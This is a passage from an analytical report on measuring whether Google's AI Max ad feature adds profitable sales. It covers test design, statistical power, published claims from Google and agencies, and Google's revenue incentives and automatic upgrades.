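Google also offers a test called Conversion Lift, which compares people or regions that see an advertiser's ads with others that don't. It therefore can't isolate the extra sales that come from AI Max. In the version based on people, the control group is "shown the next ad in the auction", according to Google's *Set up Conversion Lift measurement*. The version based on regions supports Shopping campaigns, but it too can only compare ads with no ads.

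The result is also easy to confuse with marginal ROAS. Google's *About conversion lift* defines incremental ROAS as the extra revenue the ads caused divided by their total cost. Suppose a study of the retailer in the earlier example found that the ads caused $42,000 of its $55,000 in revenue. The incremental ROAS would be $42,000 / $12,000 = 3.5, which is above the 3.33 needed at a 30% margin. The campaign would be worth running, but the last $2,000, spent on AI Max, would still lose money.

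Conversion Lift is still useful for finding out how many sales would have happened without any ads, for example on searches for a company's own name. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Ads Conversion Lift Measurement Now Self-Service* that since October 2026, advertisers have been able to set up the user-based version for Search and Performance Max without a Google representative. They need at least 1,000 observed conversions and a campaign budget of $5,000. This version doesn't support travel ads, and Google doesn't list Shopping among the campaign types it covers.

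| Design | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | Whether the account's totals changed | Whether AI Max caused the change |
| One-click experiment | The effect on sales credited to one Search campaign | Sales taken from other campaigns or free results |
| Products divided at random | The effect on the chosen products | Sales taken from the shop's other products |
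| Advertiser's own geographic test | The effect on all sales, including those from other campaigns | Small effects, unless the regions have many sales |
| Conversion Lift | The value of showing ads at all | The extra value of AI Max |

### How long to run the test

Google leaves the first seven days out of its experiment results, according to its *Experiments FAQs*. The results of a test that runs from 1 to 31 December therefore cover only 8 to 31 December. The advertiser also has to allow for the time between a click and a sale, which may be minutes for socks but three weeks for a sofa.

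For many retailers, six to eight weeks is a sensible minimum for the test. This gives AI Max a week or two to settle and leaves at least four full weeks to measure, with some time for late sales. The retailer should avoid big holidays and choose the end date in advance, because if it checks every day and stops as soon as AI Max is ahead, the lead may be due to chance.

The number of sales in a test matters more than the number of weeks it runs. If a campaign would normally get 400 sales in a month, chance alone will often move the total by about 20, the square root of 400. If each of a test's two arms would normally get *n* sales, the difference between them will typically be about √(2*n*), even if AI Max has no effect.

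A common standard is to accept a 5% risk of mistaking chance for a real difference and to want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The true difference then has to be about 2.8 times the typical chance difference. If *d* is the gain as a fraction of sales, this means *d* × *n* = 2.8 × √(2*n*), which gives a rough rule:

sales needed in each arm = 16 / *d*²

The last column applies this to a campaign with 400 sales a month, divided equally between the arms.

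| True gain in sales | Sales needed in each arm | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 178 | About 1 month |
| 20% | 400 | 2 months |
| 10% | 1,600 | 8 months |
| 5% | 6,400 | 32 months |

Marginal ROAS is even harder to measure. If every order in the earlier example is worth $100, the retailer gets 500 orders without AI Max and 550 with it. If these are the results of the two arms of a test, chance could account for a difference of about 64 orders either way. The true effect could range from a loss of 14 orders to a gain of 114, which puts the marginal ROAS between about −0.7 and 5.7, a range that includes both a clear loss and a clear profit at either margin.

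Suppose AI Max raises the retailer's sales by 10%, at a marginal ROAS of 2.5. To break even at a 30% margin, the retailer would need a marginal ROAS of 3.33, which means a 13.3% increase in sales. Detecting that difference of 3.3 percentage points would take roughly 14,000 orders in each arm.

Most small advertisers will never have that many. They can still find out whether AI Max does very well or very badly, and they can combine several similar campaigns to get more data. Earlier steps, such as adding a product to the basket, happen more often than sales, but they can't replace sales as the main measure because AI Max may bring in people who fill baskets and don't buy.

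If the test is inconclusive, the advertiser has to decide how much it is willing to risk on a gain it can't measure, rather than take the result as a reason to keep AI Max on.

### Budgets and total sales

If a campaign always spends its full budget, the experiment shows only whether AI Max brings in more revenue from the same money. With a budget of $400 a day, each arm spends $200, so AI Max can only replace some clicks with others. If the trial arm brings in $900 a day and the control arm brings in $1,000, the new clicks are worth less than the ones they replaced. Marginal ROAS can't be calculated because the extra spend is zero.

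That is the right test for a retailer that plans to keep the same budget. If it would spend more on AI Max, it should raise the campaign's budget before the test so that neither arm runs out of money. It should keep the same target ROAS in both arms and avoid changing prices or landing pages during the test.

On 17 August 2026, Google began changing how it bids in campaigns that are short of budget and have a target CPA or ROAS. PPC Land warns that this change overlapped with the automatic moves to AI Max in September, which made it hard to tell what caused any change in results. This is mainly a problem for before-and-after comparisons, because the bidding change should affect both arms of a test that run at the same time.

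The retailer should base the final calculation on its own order records, because Google Ads can count sales that customers later cancel or return. It should add up revenue from every source and ad spend from every campaign. In a geographic test, it can calculate these totals for each group of regions. With the one-click experiment, it can only check whether the account's totals fit the result. If the trial arm gains 40 sales a month but total sales don't rise after the retailer fully turns on AI Max, it should suspect that those sales came from its other campaigns.

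### Finding out what went wrong

A test can show that AI Max lost money, but the retailer needs Google's reports to find out why.

| Fault | Where to look | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant searches | Search terms report | Products the company doesn't sell, or many clicks without a sale |
| Sales taken from other campaigns | Search terms and sales for the whole account | Old search terms that now appear under AI Max |
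| Brand searches counted as new demand | Search terms report | The company's name, including misspellings |
| Wrong landing pages | Landing pages report | Pages that Google selected and that rarely lead to a sale |
| Wrong claims in ad text | Asset report | False or outdated lines marked "Google AI" |

In September 2026, Google announced a single report covering the whole path from search to landing page, and Schwartz reported that it was coming "soon". On 13 October, Natasha Kaurra posted on LinkedIn a new report from a live Google Ads account. Rijo (2026) explains in *Google Ads search terms report adds 4 source columns for AI Max* that each row combines a search term with the headline, description and landing page that went with it. Four new columns show whether each part came from the advertiser or from Google's automation. Google had not announced these columns by 25 October, so some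 advertisers may not have them yet.

The account belonged to a car wash, and many of its clicks came from the search "car wash near me", which Google labelled "AI Max expanded matches". A car wash would obviously bid on this search, and an ordinary keyword could have matched it. The label shows how Google matched the search, but the car wash can't use it to tell whether the customer was new. The columns that Rijo lists include clicks but not sales, so an advertiser also needs the ordinary search terms report.

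To find irrelevant searches, the advertiser can open the view called "Search terms and landing pages from AI Max". Google's *About reporting in AI Max for Search campaigns* warns that filtering the report by the match type "AI Max" can give totals that are too low because it leaves out "Other search terms". The two AI Max totals at the bottom of the keywords report together show the full amount of AI Max traffic. One is for matches that expand on the advertiser's keywords, and the other is for matches based on its pages and ads.

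A few clicks without a sale don't prove that a search is bad. If one click in twenty normally leads to a sale, there is a 21% chance of getting no sales from 30 clicks. After 60 clicks, the chance falls to about 5%. Many AI Max searches get only one or two clicks, so it helps to group them by a shared word, such as "free" or "repair". Google advises reviewing search terms every one or two weeks and using negative keywords sparingly. Caution makes sense for odd-looking searches that might lead to sales, but a shop can immediately block searches for products it doesn't sell.

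**Sales taken from other campaigns.** Before turning on AI Max, the retailer should save several months of search terms from all its campaigns. It can then check how many of the sales credited to AI Max came from searches that already brought it sales. If 260 of the 400 sales came from those searches, AI Max probably took many of them from other campaigns. The other 140 might not all be new either, because the same shoppers could have found the retailer through a different search.

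**Brand searches can be counted as new demand.** The retailer should recalculate its results without searches for its own name. If those searches account for 120 of the 400 sales and $1,200 of the $12,000 spent on AI Max, the other 280 sales cost about $39 each, compared with $30 when brand searches are included. An advertiser can also exclude these searches from the test from the start with the setting for unbranded searches, which Google introduced in June 2026, according to PPC Land.

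Search Engine Land recommends using the combined view of searches, headlines and landing pages to find product searches that lead to a general category page. Someone who searches for "grey cotton lounge set" and lands on a page of dressing gowns may leave, even though the search was a good match. In that case, the retailer should correct the landing page and keep showing ads for that search.

**Wrong claims in ad text.** An ad that promises free returns when the shop charges for them may sell very well, so sales figures won't reveal the mistake. Someone at the shop has to read the text Google generates, even if the test shows a profit. Google marks this text as "Google AI" in the "Added by" column of the asset report. The shop should also check customer complaints and returned orders for the same false promise.

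## What the published results show

Google reports that AI Max brings more sales at about the same efficiency. Agencies and software firms that have studied their clients' accounts mostly report smaller or more expensive gains. Almost all of these results come from Search campaigns, so they are a weak guide to Shopping and travel ads.

### Google's averages

According to Google's *About AI Max for Search campaigns*, advertisers who turn on AI Max typically get 14% more conversions or conversion value (the total worth of the conversions) at a similar CPA or ROAS. This is Google's best-known figure, and it is easy to confuse with several other averages Google has given.

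| Average gain | What Google compares | Advertisers in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | AI Max on or off | Non-retail |
| 27% | AI Max on or off, in campaigns that rely on exact and phrase match | Non-retail |
| 7% | All three AI Max features or search term matching alone | Non-retail |
| 15% | Campaigns with AI Max or Performance Max, against an unstated baseline | Unstated |
| About 5% | AI Max for Shopping on or off | Retailers |

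The first three figures come from Google's internal data and, according to their footnotes, cover only non-retail advertisers. The clothing shop therefore can't use them to forecast its own results, even for its Search campaigns.

In his May 2026 keynote, *Google Marketing Live 2026*, Google's chief business officer described the 27% figure as the gain over "manual campaigns" (Schindler, 2026). The footnote limits the figure to campaigns that got more than 70% of their conversions or conversion value from exact or phrase match keywords. An advertiser that already uses broad match has fewer new searches to reach and should expect a smaller gain.

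Ervin used the 7% figure to compare the full set of AI Max features with search term matching alone. It is not a reduced version of the 14%, although Digiday's *'CPC pain is real'* presents it as the average gain from AI Max. Suppose a campaign has 250 sales without AI Max and 270 with search term matching. Adding the other two features would bring it to about 289, which is 7% more than 270 but almost 16% more than 250.

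The 15% figure comes from a call that Alphabet, Google's parent company, held with analysts in July 2026. According to Shopifreaks, it covers campaigns that use AI Max or Performance Max, so it doesn't measure the effect of AI Max alone.

Only the 5% figure is about Shopping campaigns. Outrank's *What Does AI Max for Google Shopping Mean for Advertisers?* attributes it to Google's internal global data from 2026 and gives the same condition, a similar CPA or ROAS. Outrank is an advertising agency repeating Google's number, so this is not an independent result. Google gave no figure when it announced the Shopping version in April.

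Google doesn't explain how close a CPA has to be to count as "similar", and even a small difference can greatly affect profit on the extra sales. For example, a campaign that spends $10,000 and gets 250 sales worth $160 each has a CPA of $40 and a ROAS of 4. If AI Max adds 14%, or 35 sales, and the CPA stays at $40, the extra sales also cost $40 each. If the CPA rises by 5% to $42, which most people would still call similar, total spend becomes $11,970 and the extra sales cost about $56 each. The marginal ROAS is then about 2.8 instead of 4.

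Google also doesn't say how many advertisers are in the averages, how much their results varied or how many of them lost money. Smarter Ecommerce's *The Ultimate Guide to AI Max for…* points out that Google gives the same 14% for conversions and conversion value, but for broad match it quotes 25% more conversions and only 12% more value. Broader matching seems to bring in cheaper orders, and Smarter Ecommerce finds it suspicious that AI Max would not do the same.

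### What the customer cases leave out

Google publishes stories about individual companies as well as averages. The Hilton figures and the first set of Etsy figures below come from Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), and most of the others come from Google's *5 brands driving growth on the AI Search frontier*. The 16% rise in Lufthansa's conversion rate comes from Google's guide to its May marketing event (2026).

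| Company | Reported result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hilton EMEA (Europe, the Middle East and Africa) | A third more clicks "for a fifth of the spend"; average booking value up 55% | The number of bookings, and what the spend is a fifth of |
| Etsy | Search volume up 10%, with 15% of "those queries" new to the business | Sales and costs |
| Etsy, 2025 holidays | Sales up 36% on the year before; new buyers up 21% | AI Max's share of the increase, and the change in spend |
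| Lufthansa | ROAS up 24%; conversion rate up 16%; 66% fewer destination campaigns | Bookings, spend and the effect of merging campaigns |
| IKEA U.S. | Store visits up 127%; unbranded clicks up 65%; incremental ROAS up 28% | How IKEA measured incremental ROAS |
| SkinCeuticals (L'Oréal) | ROAS up 126%; conversion rate up 33% | The size and length of the test |
| Royal Canin | Conversions up 263% at the same spend; CPA down 73% | What counts as a conversion |

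Google doesn't describe a control group for any of these companies. The SkinCeuticals case comes closest, because L'Oréal tested AI Max against its existing keyword strategy, but Google doesn't explain how L'Oréal ran the test.

Hilton's result sounds the most impressive but is the hardest to interpret. Taken literally, a third more clicks for a fifth of the money means that the price per click fell by 85%. A drop that large suggests that Hilton was buying a different kind of click, or that the fifth refers to something other than its earlier spend. The rise in booking value is also hard to judge without the number of bookings, because revenue would have fallen if bookings dropped by more than about 35%.

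Etsy's first result may mean that its ads matched 110 searches for every 100 before, and that only one or two of the extra ten were new to the company. The holiday figure covers unbranded Search ads, and Google attributes the increase only "partially" to AI Max. Etsy also used flexible budgets to follow demand. Higher spending and a better holiday season may also explain some of the growth.

Lufthansa's ROAS could have risen whether its bookings grew or fell. If an airline cuts its ad spend from $100,000 to $50,000 and its revenue from ads falls from $500,000 to $310,000, its ROAS rises by 24%, from 5.0 to 6.2, even though it loses 38% of that revenue. There is no sign that this happened to Lufthansa, but the published figures don't rule it out. Lufthansa also merged many of its campaigns, which could have improved its results even without AI Max.

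IKEA reports incremental ROAS, which is the most useful kind of figure because it counts only revenue that the ads caused. But such figures can come from either controlled experiments or statistical models, which aren't equally reliable.

An older case is more informative for advertisers who already use automation. MyConnect, an Australian company that connects homes to utilities, got 16% more leads at a 13% lower CPA, according to PPC Land's *Google's AI Max for Search campaigns deliver meh results, industry tests reveal*. Its spend therefore rose by only about 1%. MyConnect was already using broad match and automated bidding, so the gains didn't come simply from adopting them. However, a lead is an enquiry and may never become a sale.

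Google chose all of these stories, which weakens them as evidence. More than 500,000 advertisers use AI Max, so even if it had no effect on average, thousands of them would have had an excellent few months after turning it on.

### Smarter Ecommerce's retail data

Smarter Ecommerce published the largest outside analysis in November 2025. It covers more than 250 Search campaigns run by retailers, a group that Google's main averages omit. PPC Land's *Independent tests show AI Max underperforms traditional match types* reports that sales through AI Max had a ROAS about 35% lower than sales from other match types in the same campaigns. AI Max clicks cost more per sale, and the average order was smaller.

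This looks like a direct contradiction of Google's claim, but AI Max accounted for only 5% of spend in those campaigns. Suppose a retailer spends $10,000, with $500 of it on AI Max. If the other $9,500 earns a ROAS of 4 and AI Max earns 35% less, or 2.6, the totals are:

- other match types: $9,500 × 4 = $38,000
- AI Max: $500 × 2.6 = $1,300
- whole campaign: $39,300 / $10,000 = 3.93

The campaign's ROAS stays similar, falling from 4 to 3.93, but a retailer with a 25% margin loses money on the $500 because it needs a marginal ROAS above 4 to make a profit.

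Smarter Ecommerce's newer figures are more favorable to AI Max. The company's guide, updated in March 2026, again covers more than 250 campaigns and reports that AI Max added a median of 13% to conversion value. Conversions from AI Max cost a median of 16% more than the campaign's other conversions. The median difference in ROAS was zero.

The firm doesn't explain why AI Max went from a 35% lower ROAS to no difference in four months. Google may have improved the system, the sample may have changed, or the firm may have averaged the campaigns differently in the two analyses.

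The 13% uplift may also overstate how much revenue AI Max added. Smarter Ecommerce calculated it by dividing the revenue credited to AI Max by the revenue from the rest of the campaign. If ordinary keywords bring in $40,000 and AI Max is credited with $5,200, the uplift is 13%, even if many of those buyers would have come through the keywords anyway. The firm acknowledges that it did not adjust for this.

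The spread of results is more useful to a retailer than the median. In some campaigns, AI Max earned a ROAS 42% higher than the rest of the campaign, and in others 35% lower. Results were spread fairly evenly across this range, so Smarter Ecommerce compares turning on AI Max to a coin toss. Only 22% of campaigns ended up close to their original ROAS target, according to Search Engine Journal's *What SMEC's Data Reveals About AI Max Performance*.

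Two of the firm's examples show how a campaign can end up near the bottom. In one client's account, nearly all the searches AI Max added were for competitors' brands, and they made up 69% of the account's Search impressions. In another campaign, half of the 500,000 monthly impressions were on Google's search partners, other websites that carry its search ads. The conversion rate there was 0.07%, compared with 3.04% on Google itself. An advertiser can fix the first problem with negative keywords or brand exclusions and the second by opting out of search partners.

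### What 13% and 16% mean for profit

Any return calculated from the two medians depends on what the 16% refers to. In Smarter Ecommerce's own account, only the AI Max conversions cost 16% more. Search Engine Journal lists the figure as a "median CPA increase", which a reader could easily take to mean that the whole campaign's CPA rose by 16%.

The table applies both readings to the campaign with $10,000 in spend and $40,000 in revenue, assuming AI Max orders are worth the same as other orders. The last column uses the median ROAS difference of zero instead of the 16%.

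| | AI Max sales cost 16% more | Whole campaign's CPA rises 16% | AI Max has the same ROAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra revenue | $5,200 | $5,200 | $5,200 |
| Extra spend | $1,508 | $3,108 | $1,300 |
| Marginal ROAS | 3.4 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| Margin needed to break even | 29% | 60% | 25% |

On the correct reading, a shop with a 35% margin makes money if every AI Max sale is one it would not otherwise have made. The misreading would make AI Max look like a bad deal for almost any retailer.

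The first and last columns are inconsistent, although both use Smarter Ecommerce's medians. Both could be right if AI Max orders were worth 16% more than other orders, but the firm found in November that they were worth less. More likely, the medians describe different campaigns. For example, AI Max might add 5%, 13% and 30% to the conversion value of three campaigns, with its sales costing 16% more, 40% more and 10% less than each campaign's other sales. The medians would be 13% and 16%, but no campaign would have both. If AI Max orders were worth the same as other orders, the three marginal returns would be about 3.4, 2.9 and 4.4. A retailer with a 30% margin would lose money on AI Max in the second campaign and make money on it in the other two.

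### How many of the searches are new to the account

The calculations above assume that AI Max takes no sales from the retailer's other campaigns. Brainlabs, an advertising agency, has published one of the few estimates of how often this assumption fails. In Search Engine Land's *What 23 tests reveal about Google AI Max performance*, Andy Goodwin, who leads the agency's paid search work, describes 23 tests for 16 advertisers over nine months.

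In campaigns that used AI Max, searches those campaigns had never reached before added an average of 7% to conversion value. Brainlabs then checked the rest of each account and found that the advertiser's other campaigns had already reached 54% of those searches. Counting only the 46% that were new to the advertiser reduces the gain to about 3%.

This 7% is unrelated to Google's 7%. It is also a rough estimate, because multiplying 7% by 46% assumes that new and old searches are equally valuable. The advertisers already used a lot of broad match, so a company with a short list of exact match keywords might gain more. But some people who typed a new search would have found the company another way.

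Applying the 46% to Smarter Ecommerce's medians gives a rough idea of the effect of overlap, though the two firms studied different advertisers. Of the $5,200 in extra revenue, $2,392 would be new and $2,808 would be diverted from other campaigns. If those campaigns had a ROAS of 4, they would spend $702 less. The account's total spend would rise by $806, and the marginal ROAS would be about 3.0. If the diverted buyers had previously come through free search results, there would be no saving, and the marginal ROAS would be about 1.6.

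Brainlabs is still positive about AI Max. Goodwin calls a 3% gain "great" for accounts that were already so automated. He recommends turning on all three features because tests that did so had a success rate 40% higher than tests of search term matching alone. But Goodwin doesn't define success, and only about half of the 23 tests used text customization. The groups are so small that the gap could disappear if two or three tests had turned out differently.

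The agency also found that every successful test took place in an account that made little or no use of Dynamic Search Ads. This finding looks firmer because it had no exceptions. Goodwin finds it understandable, because AI Max can now do almost everything that Dynamic Search Ads can.

### Two results that critics often cite

Xavier Mantica compared AI Max with other match types for four months and published the results in November 2025. A conversion cost $100.37 through AI Max, $52.69 through exact match and $43.97 through phrase match. AI Max therefore cost 90% more per conversion than exact match and 128% more than phrase match. PPC Land mistakenly gives 90% as the difference from phrase match.

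Mantica also reported the cost of close variants, which are searches Google treats as near matches to a keyword. For phrase match, these cost $97.67 per conversion, almost as much as AI Max. Much of AI Max's extra cost may therefore come from looser matching in general. PPC Land doesn't report how many conversions the figures cover, so it's hard to know how far they apply to other advertisers.

The other result comes from Ezra Sackett of the agency Monks, who looked at about 30,000 search terms from several clients in August 2025. Sackett reported that "99% of impressions have 0 conversions", a figure that PPC Land was still citing in 2026. Taken literally, this is unremarkable, because 99.75% of impressions bring no sale in a healthy campaign where 5% of impressions lead to a click and 5% of clicks lead to a sale.

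Sackett may have meant that 99% of the impressions were on search terms that never produced a sale. That would be more worrying, but to judge it you would need the same figure for the clients' ordinary keywords and the amount the clients spent. Rare searches often produce no sales because they get so few clicks. The data also came from the first months of the beta, and Sackett advised disappointed advertisers to try again later that year or in 2026.

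### How both sides can be right

Google agrees with its critics that the extra customers AI Max brings in may cost more, because the advertiser's keywords already bring in the easiest ones to win. When advertisers asked why the CPA or ROAS of AI Max sometimes looks different from that of their other match types, Ginny Marvin of Google replied that this often comes down to "the cost of incrementality". Smarter Ecommerce quotes this reply with approval and complains only that Google's main sales claim doesn't mention it.

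Marvin also advises advertisers to look at whether the whole campaign gets more conversions or value at its target, rather than compare match types in isolation, according to Search Engine Land's *How to tell if Google’s AI Max for search is actually working*. Much of the apparent contradiction arises because Google reports the average for all of a campaign's sales, including the cheap ones it already had, while Smarter Ecommerce and Mantica isolate the sales credited to AI Max. As the 5% example showed, the figure for AI Max sales can be poor while the campaign average barely changes.

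Comparing match types can also understate AI Max's effect. Google can rewrite an ad for someone whose search matches an ordinary keyword, and if the new text leads to a sale, the keyword gets the credit. Brainlabs found some evidence that this happens. After its clients turned on text customization, their average Quality Score (Google's 1-to-10 rating of a keyword's ads and landing pages) rose from 6.8 to 7.3 on searches identical to their keywords. Brainlabs had no control group, so something else may have caused the rise.

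The comparison can also make AI Max look better than it is, because any easy sales it takes from other campaigns count as its own. Judging one campaign as a whole, as Marvin advises, doesn't reveal this. Brainlabs had to look at the whole account to find that more than half of the "new" searches weren't new to it.

Results also seem to depend on the targeting advertisers already use. Google reports gains of 27% for campaigns that rely on exact and phrase match and 14% for advertisers in general, while Brainlabs found about 3% in accounts with plenty of broad match. The samples and methods differ, but the order is what one would expect if AI Max mostly fills gaps left by other tools. Smarter Ecommerce found that nearly half of the online retailers using AI Max were also running both Dynamic Search Ads and Performance Max, so the advertisers who adopt AI Max most readily may have the fewest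 gaps to fill.

Some of the disagreement is real, however. Smarter Ecommerce says Google insists that AI Max conversions are strictly incremental, and it strongly disagrees. The Brainlabs data support Smarter Ecommerce, at least for advertisers who already automate heavily. Google could answer the objection by publishing experiments that count sales across whole accounts.

Rising click prices make comparisons over time harder to interpret. Four media buyers who spoke to Digiday in spring 2026 were mostly positive about AI Max's first year, but clients of one agency, Mediaplus, were paying 10% to 15% more per click than a year earlier. That increase would raise an advertiser's CPA by about as much even if AI Max had changed nothing. An experiment avoids this problem because higher prices affect both arms equally. But if AI Max raises prices by bringing more advertisers into each auction, as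 some of the buyers suspect, a single advertiser's experiment can't detect it, because that increase also affects both arms.

### The gap for Shopping and travel

Nobody appears to have published independent test results for AI Max for Shopping yet, even though more retailers have had access since July 2026. Retailers have only Google's 5% average and the evidence from Search campaigns, which may not apply to Shopping. A Shopping campaign has no keywords to expand, and standard Shopping ads already match products to a wide range of searches. This could be why Google's figure is lower for Shopping than for Search, but Google hasn't given a reason.

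Travel companies have even less evidence. PPC Land noted in April 2026 that Smarter Ecommerce had studied retailers, and that independent tests would be needed to show whether travel is different. It could be, since a hotel booking is often worth far more than a clothing order, and travellers tend to describe what they want in detail. Hilton's and Lufthansa's results can't establish whether it is. Alphabet presented Hilton's results the day before Google announced Search campaigns for Travel, so they can't show how hotel ads perform in the new campaigns.

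Most retailers would struggle to check the 5% figure themselves, since a retailer whose campaign brings in 400 sales a month would need about 32 months to detect a gain that small.

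## What Google gains, and how free advertisers are to refuse

Google earns money from every click on an ad, including clicks by people who would have bought anyway, so it can gain from AI Max even when the advertiser loses money. In an earlier example, AI Max raised a retailer's ad spend by $2,000 and its revenue by $5,000. If the retailer's margin were 30%, it would lose $500, while Google would collect the $2,000.

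### Search revenue in 2026

Alphabet reported $60.4 billion in advertising revenue from Search and related services for the first quarter of 2026, with retail and finance contributing most to the growth. PPC Land gives the second-quarter figure, and Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives the third-quarter figure.

| Quarter of 2026 | Search revenue | Growth on the year before |
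|---|---|---|
| First | $60.4 billion | 19% |
| Second | $63.3 billion | 17% |
| Third | $63.35 billion | 12% |

Search revenue growth slowed for two quarters in a row, although people were searching more. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years, but he did not give the rate. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, told analysts that AI Mode had contributed to the slowdown because it brings in less advertising revenue than traditional Search, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search*. Google gave other reasons, and Forrester (2026), in *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow*, considers all but one of them temporary.

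Google can earn less per search in AI Mode and still increase its total revenue if enough of those searches are extra. Suppose 1,000 ordinary searches bring in $100, and people then make 200 searches in AI Mode that bring in $10. Google's revenue rises to $110 if all 200 are extra, but falls to $90 if they replace 200 ordinary searches.

In the *Q2 2026 earnings call* in July, Pichai (2026) said that AI Mode had more than a billion monthly users and was increasing the total number of searches. Schindler's comment suggests that AI Mode also replaces some searches that would have earned more, because extra searches alone could only have added to revenue.

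AI Overviews seem to be less of a problem. In October 2025, Alphabet told analysts that the overviews earned roughly as much as ordinary results, according to the newsletter *Edition #512*.

AI Mode searches are about three times as long as traditional ones on average, and roughly one in five includes voice, an image or a document. Advertisers can't easily list keywords for searches like these, so Google has an obvious reason to want matching that doesn't depend on keywords. But many long questions have nothing to do with buying, and better matching won't make those valuable.

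Google has ways to increase this revenue besides AI Max. It is introducing ads that appear during longer AI Mode conversations in the United States. It has also opened AI Mode ads to more countries and to exact and phrase match keywords, so it can earn more from AI Mode even when advertisers refuse AI Max.

### How much comes from AI Max

Alphabet doesn't publish AI Max's revenue. The closest figure comes from Schindler, who said in April that more than 30% of customers' Search spend "now uses AI enabled campaigns AI Max or Performance Max". Thirty percent of first-quarter Search revenue would be about $18 billion, but that includes Performance Max, so it isn't an estimate for AI Max alone.

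The main difficulty is that Performance Max could account for most of the 30%, since it is older and had about eight times as many advertisers by mid-2026. Schindler did not say how much came from each.

Alphabet also doesn't explain whether it counts all spending in campaigns with AI Max turned on or only spending on the clicks that AI Max finds. In the retail campaigns that Smarter Ecommerce studied in 2025, AI Max accounted for 5% of spend. If a retailer spent $10,000 in such a campaign, Alphabet could count either $10,000 or $500.

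Schindler added that these advertisers were getting more conversions "for the same spend". If their spending stayed the same, Google would have gained no revenue from them directly. It gains if they respond to better results by spending more, and automated bidding can raise their spending without anyone deciding to. When a campaign has a target ROAS and room in its budget, a higher expected return per click leads to higher bids and more clicks.

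Future adoption figures will be harder to interpret because Google began moving some advertisers to AI Max automatically in September. A rise from 30% to 40% could mean that more advertisers like the product, or only that Google turned it on for them.

### Ads on searches that had none

Google earns nothing from a search if no advertiser is eligible for it. Suppose 1,000 people search for clothes for lounging and no shop has a keyword that matches. If AI Max matches one shop's ad to those searches, and 5% of the people click at $0.20 per click, Google earns $10.

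This can bring the shop customers it would have missed and help some of the 1,000 people find what they wanted. Shopifreaks reported in July that Google says AI Max opens billions of such searches to ads.

But Google earns the same $10 even if some of the 50 people who clicked the ad would otherwise have clicked the shop's free result.

Text customization can also increase Google's revenue without adding searches. If Google writes a headline that more people click, it sells more clicks from the same number of impressions, whether or not the extra visitors buy anything.

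### More bidders for the same search

AI Max can also bring a second advertiser into an auction that used to have only one. As a simplified example, suppose two shops have equally good ads and there is room for one. The first shop doesn't use AI Max but has an exact match keyword for "soft clothes for lounging at home". Each click on that search brings it $1 in gross profit, so it bids up to $1.

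No other shop has thought of this phrase, so the first shop pays only Google's minimum price, which is $0.20 in this example. A rival then turns on AI Max. Google judges that the rival's loungewear fits the search and enters its ad with a bid of $0.80. The first shop still wins, but it now has to beat $0.80. Ignoring the extra cent, the results for 100 clicks are:

| | One bidder | Two bidders |
|---|---|---|
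| Price per click | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| Google's revenue | $20 | $80 |
| First shop's gross profit before ads | $100 | $100 |
| First shop's profit after ads | $80 | $20 |

The first shop makes the same sales as before, but $60 of its profit now goes to Google. It can't prevent this by leaving AI Max off, because the price depends on what its rival does. The rival pays nothing because its ad never wins.

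If the rival could bid $1.50, it would win and pay $1. Google would then earn $100 from the 100 clicks, and the first shop would lose the customers. That might still be good for shoppers, if the rival bids more because its clothes suit them better.

The example illustrates a mechanism and doesn't prove that AI Max has raised prices. The effect could be smaller or absent for several reasons:

- The rival may already have been in the auction through broad match or Performance Max.
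- The rival's ad may fit the search badly. If Ad Rank were simply the bid multiplied by quality, and the rival's ad were half as good, the first shop would pay $0.40 instead of $0.80.
- The rival may have a fixed budget. If it spends more on newly matched searches, it has less left for its old ones, and prices there could fall.

If a rival's budget is fixed, its total spending doesn't change, so AI Max may only move competition from busy auctions to quiet ones. An advertiser that relies on cheap, unusual phrases would lose from this, while one that bids on popular phrases could gain.

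### What happened to click prices

Alphabet publishes the yearly change in paid clicks and average cost per click. The 2026 figures below come from *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). The 2025 figures come from *Edition #512*, which quotes Alphabet's earnings call.

| Period | Paid clicks | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | +7% | +7% |
| First nine months of 2026 | +11% | +4% |
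| Third quarter of 2026 | +8% | +4% |

In the third quarter of 2026, clicks rose 8% and the average price per click rose 4%. Together, these increases would raise revenue by about 12%, which matches the growth in Search revenue. About two-thirds of that growth came from extra clicks and one-third from higher prices. Prices rose more slowly than a year earlier, although far more advertisers were using AI Max.

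This is some evidence against a large general price rise, but the average can fall even when prices rise. Suppose advertisers buy 100 clicks at $2 each. A year later, the same clicks cost $2.10 each, and AI Max has added 10 clicks on little-used searches at $0.80 each. Advertisers now pay $218 for 110 clicks, or $1.98 each on average. That is 1% less than before, even though the clicks they were already buying cost 5% more.

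Alphabet's measure also includes clicks outside Search, in Gmail, Google Maps and Google Play, and it combines all countries and industries. Exchange rates can affect it too, because Alphabet reports in dollars. It can therefore differ greatly from what one agency's clients experience. Mediaplus's clients, for example, were paying 10% to 15% more per click in spring 2026.

To find out whether AI Max raises prices, Google would have to compare the same kinds of searches with and without the extra bidders. Google could run this test by region but hasn't published one. Advertisers can't run it themselves because they can't turn off AI Max for their rivals.

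### The automatic upgrades

Google presents AI Max as something advertisers control. In the post announcing the upgrades, Ervin promised controls that would let them "steer AI with greater precision". In the same post, Google set out a plan to turn on AI Max for advertisers who used one of three older features but hadn't chosen AI Max.

| Older feature | What it does | Automatic upgrades begin | What Google turns on |
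|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically created assets | Writes extra ad text | September 2026 | Search term matching and text customization |
| Campaign-level broad match | Applies broad match to the whole campaign | September 2026 | Search term matching |
| Dynamic Search Ads | Matches searches to web pages without keywords | February 2027 | All three AI Max features |

Google planned to begin and finish all three upgrades in September. On 11 June, it postponed the Dynamic Search Ads upgrade after advertisers said they needed more time. Google said it wanted to protect their "business results", in effect admitting that a rushed move could do harm. The new date also keeps the change out of the Christmas shopping season. Adegbola reported in August that the other two upgrades were still due to begin in September.

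Google said it would choose settings that "mirror your legacy setup". That is reasonably accurate for Dynamic Search Ads, which already match searches without keywords, generate headlines and choose landing pages, but much less so for automatically created assets, a feature that only generates text.

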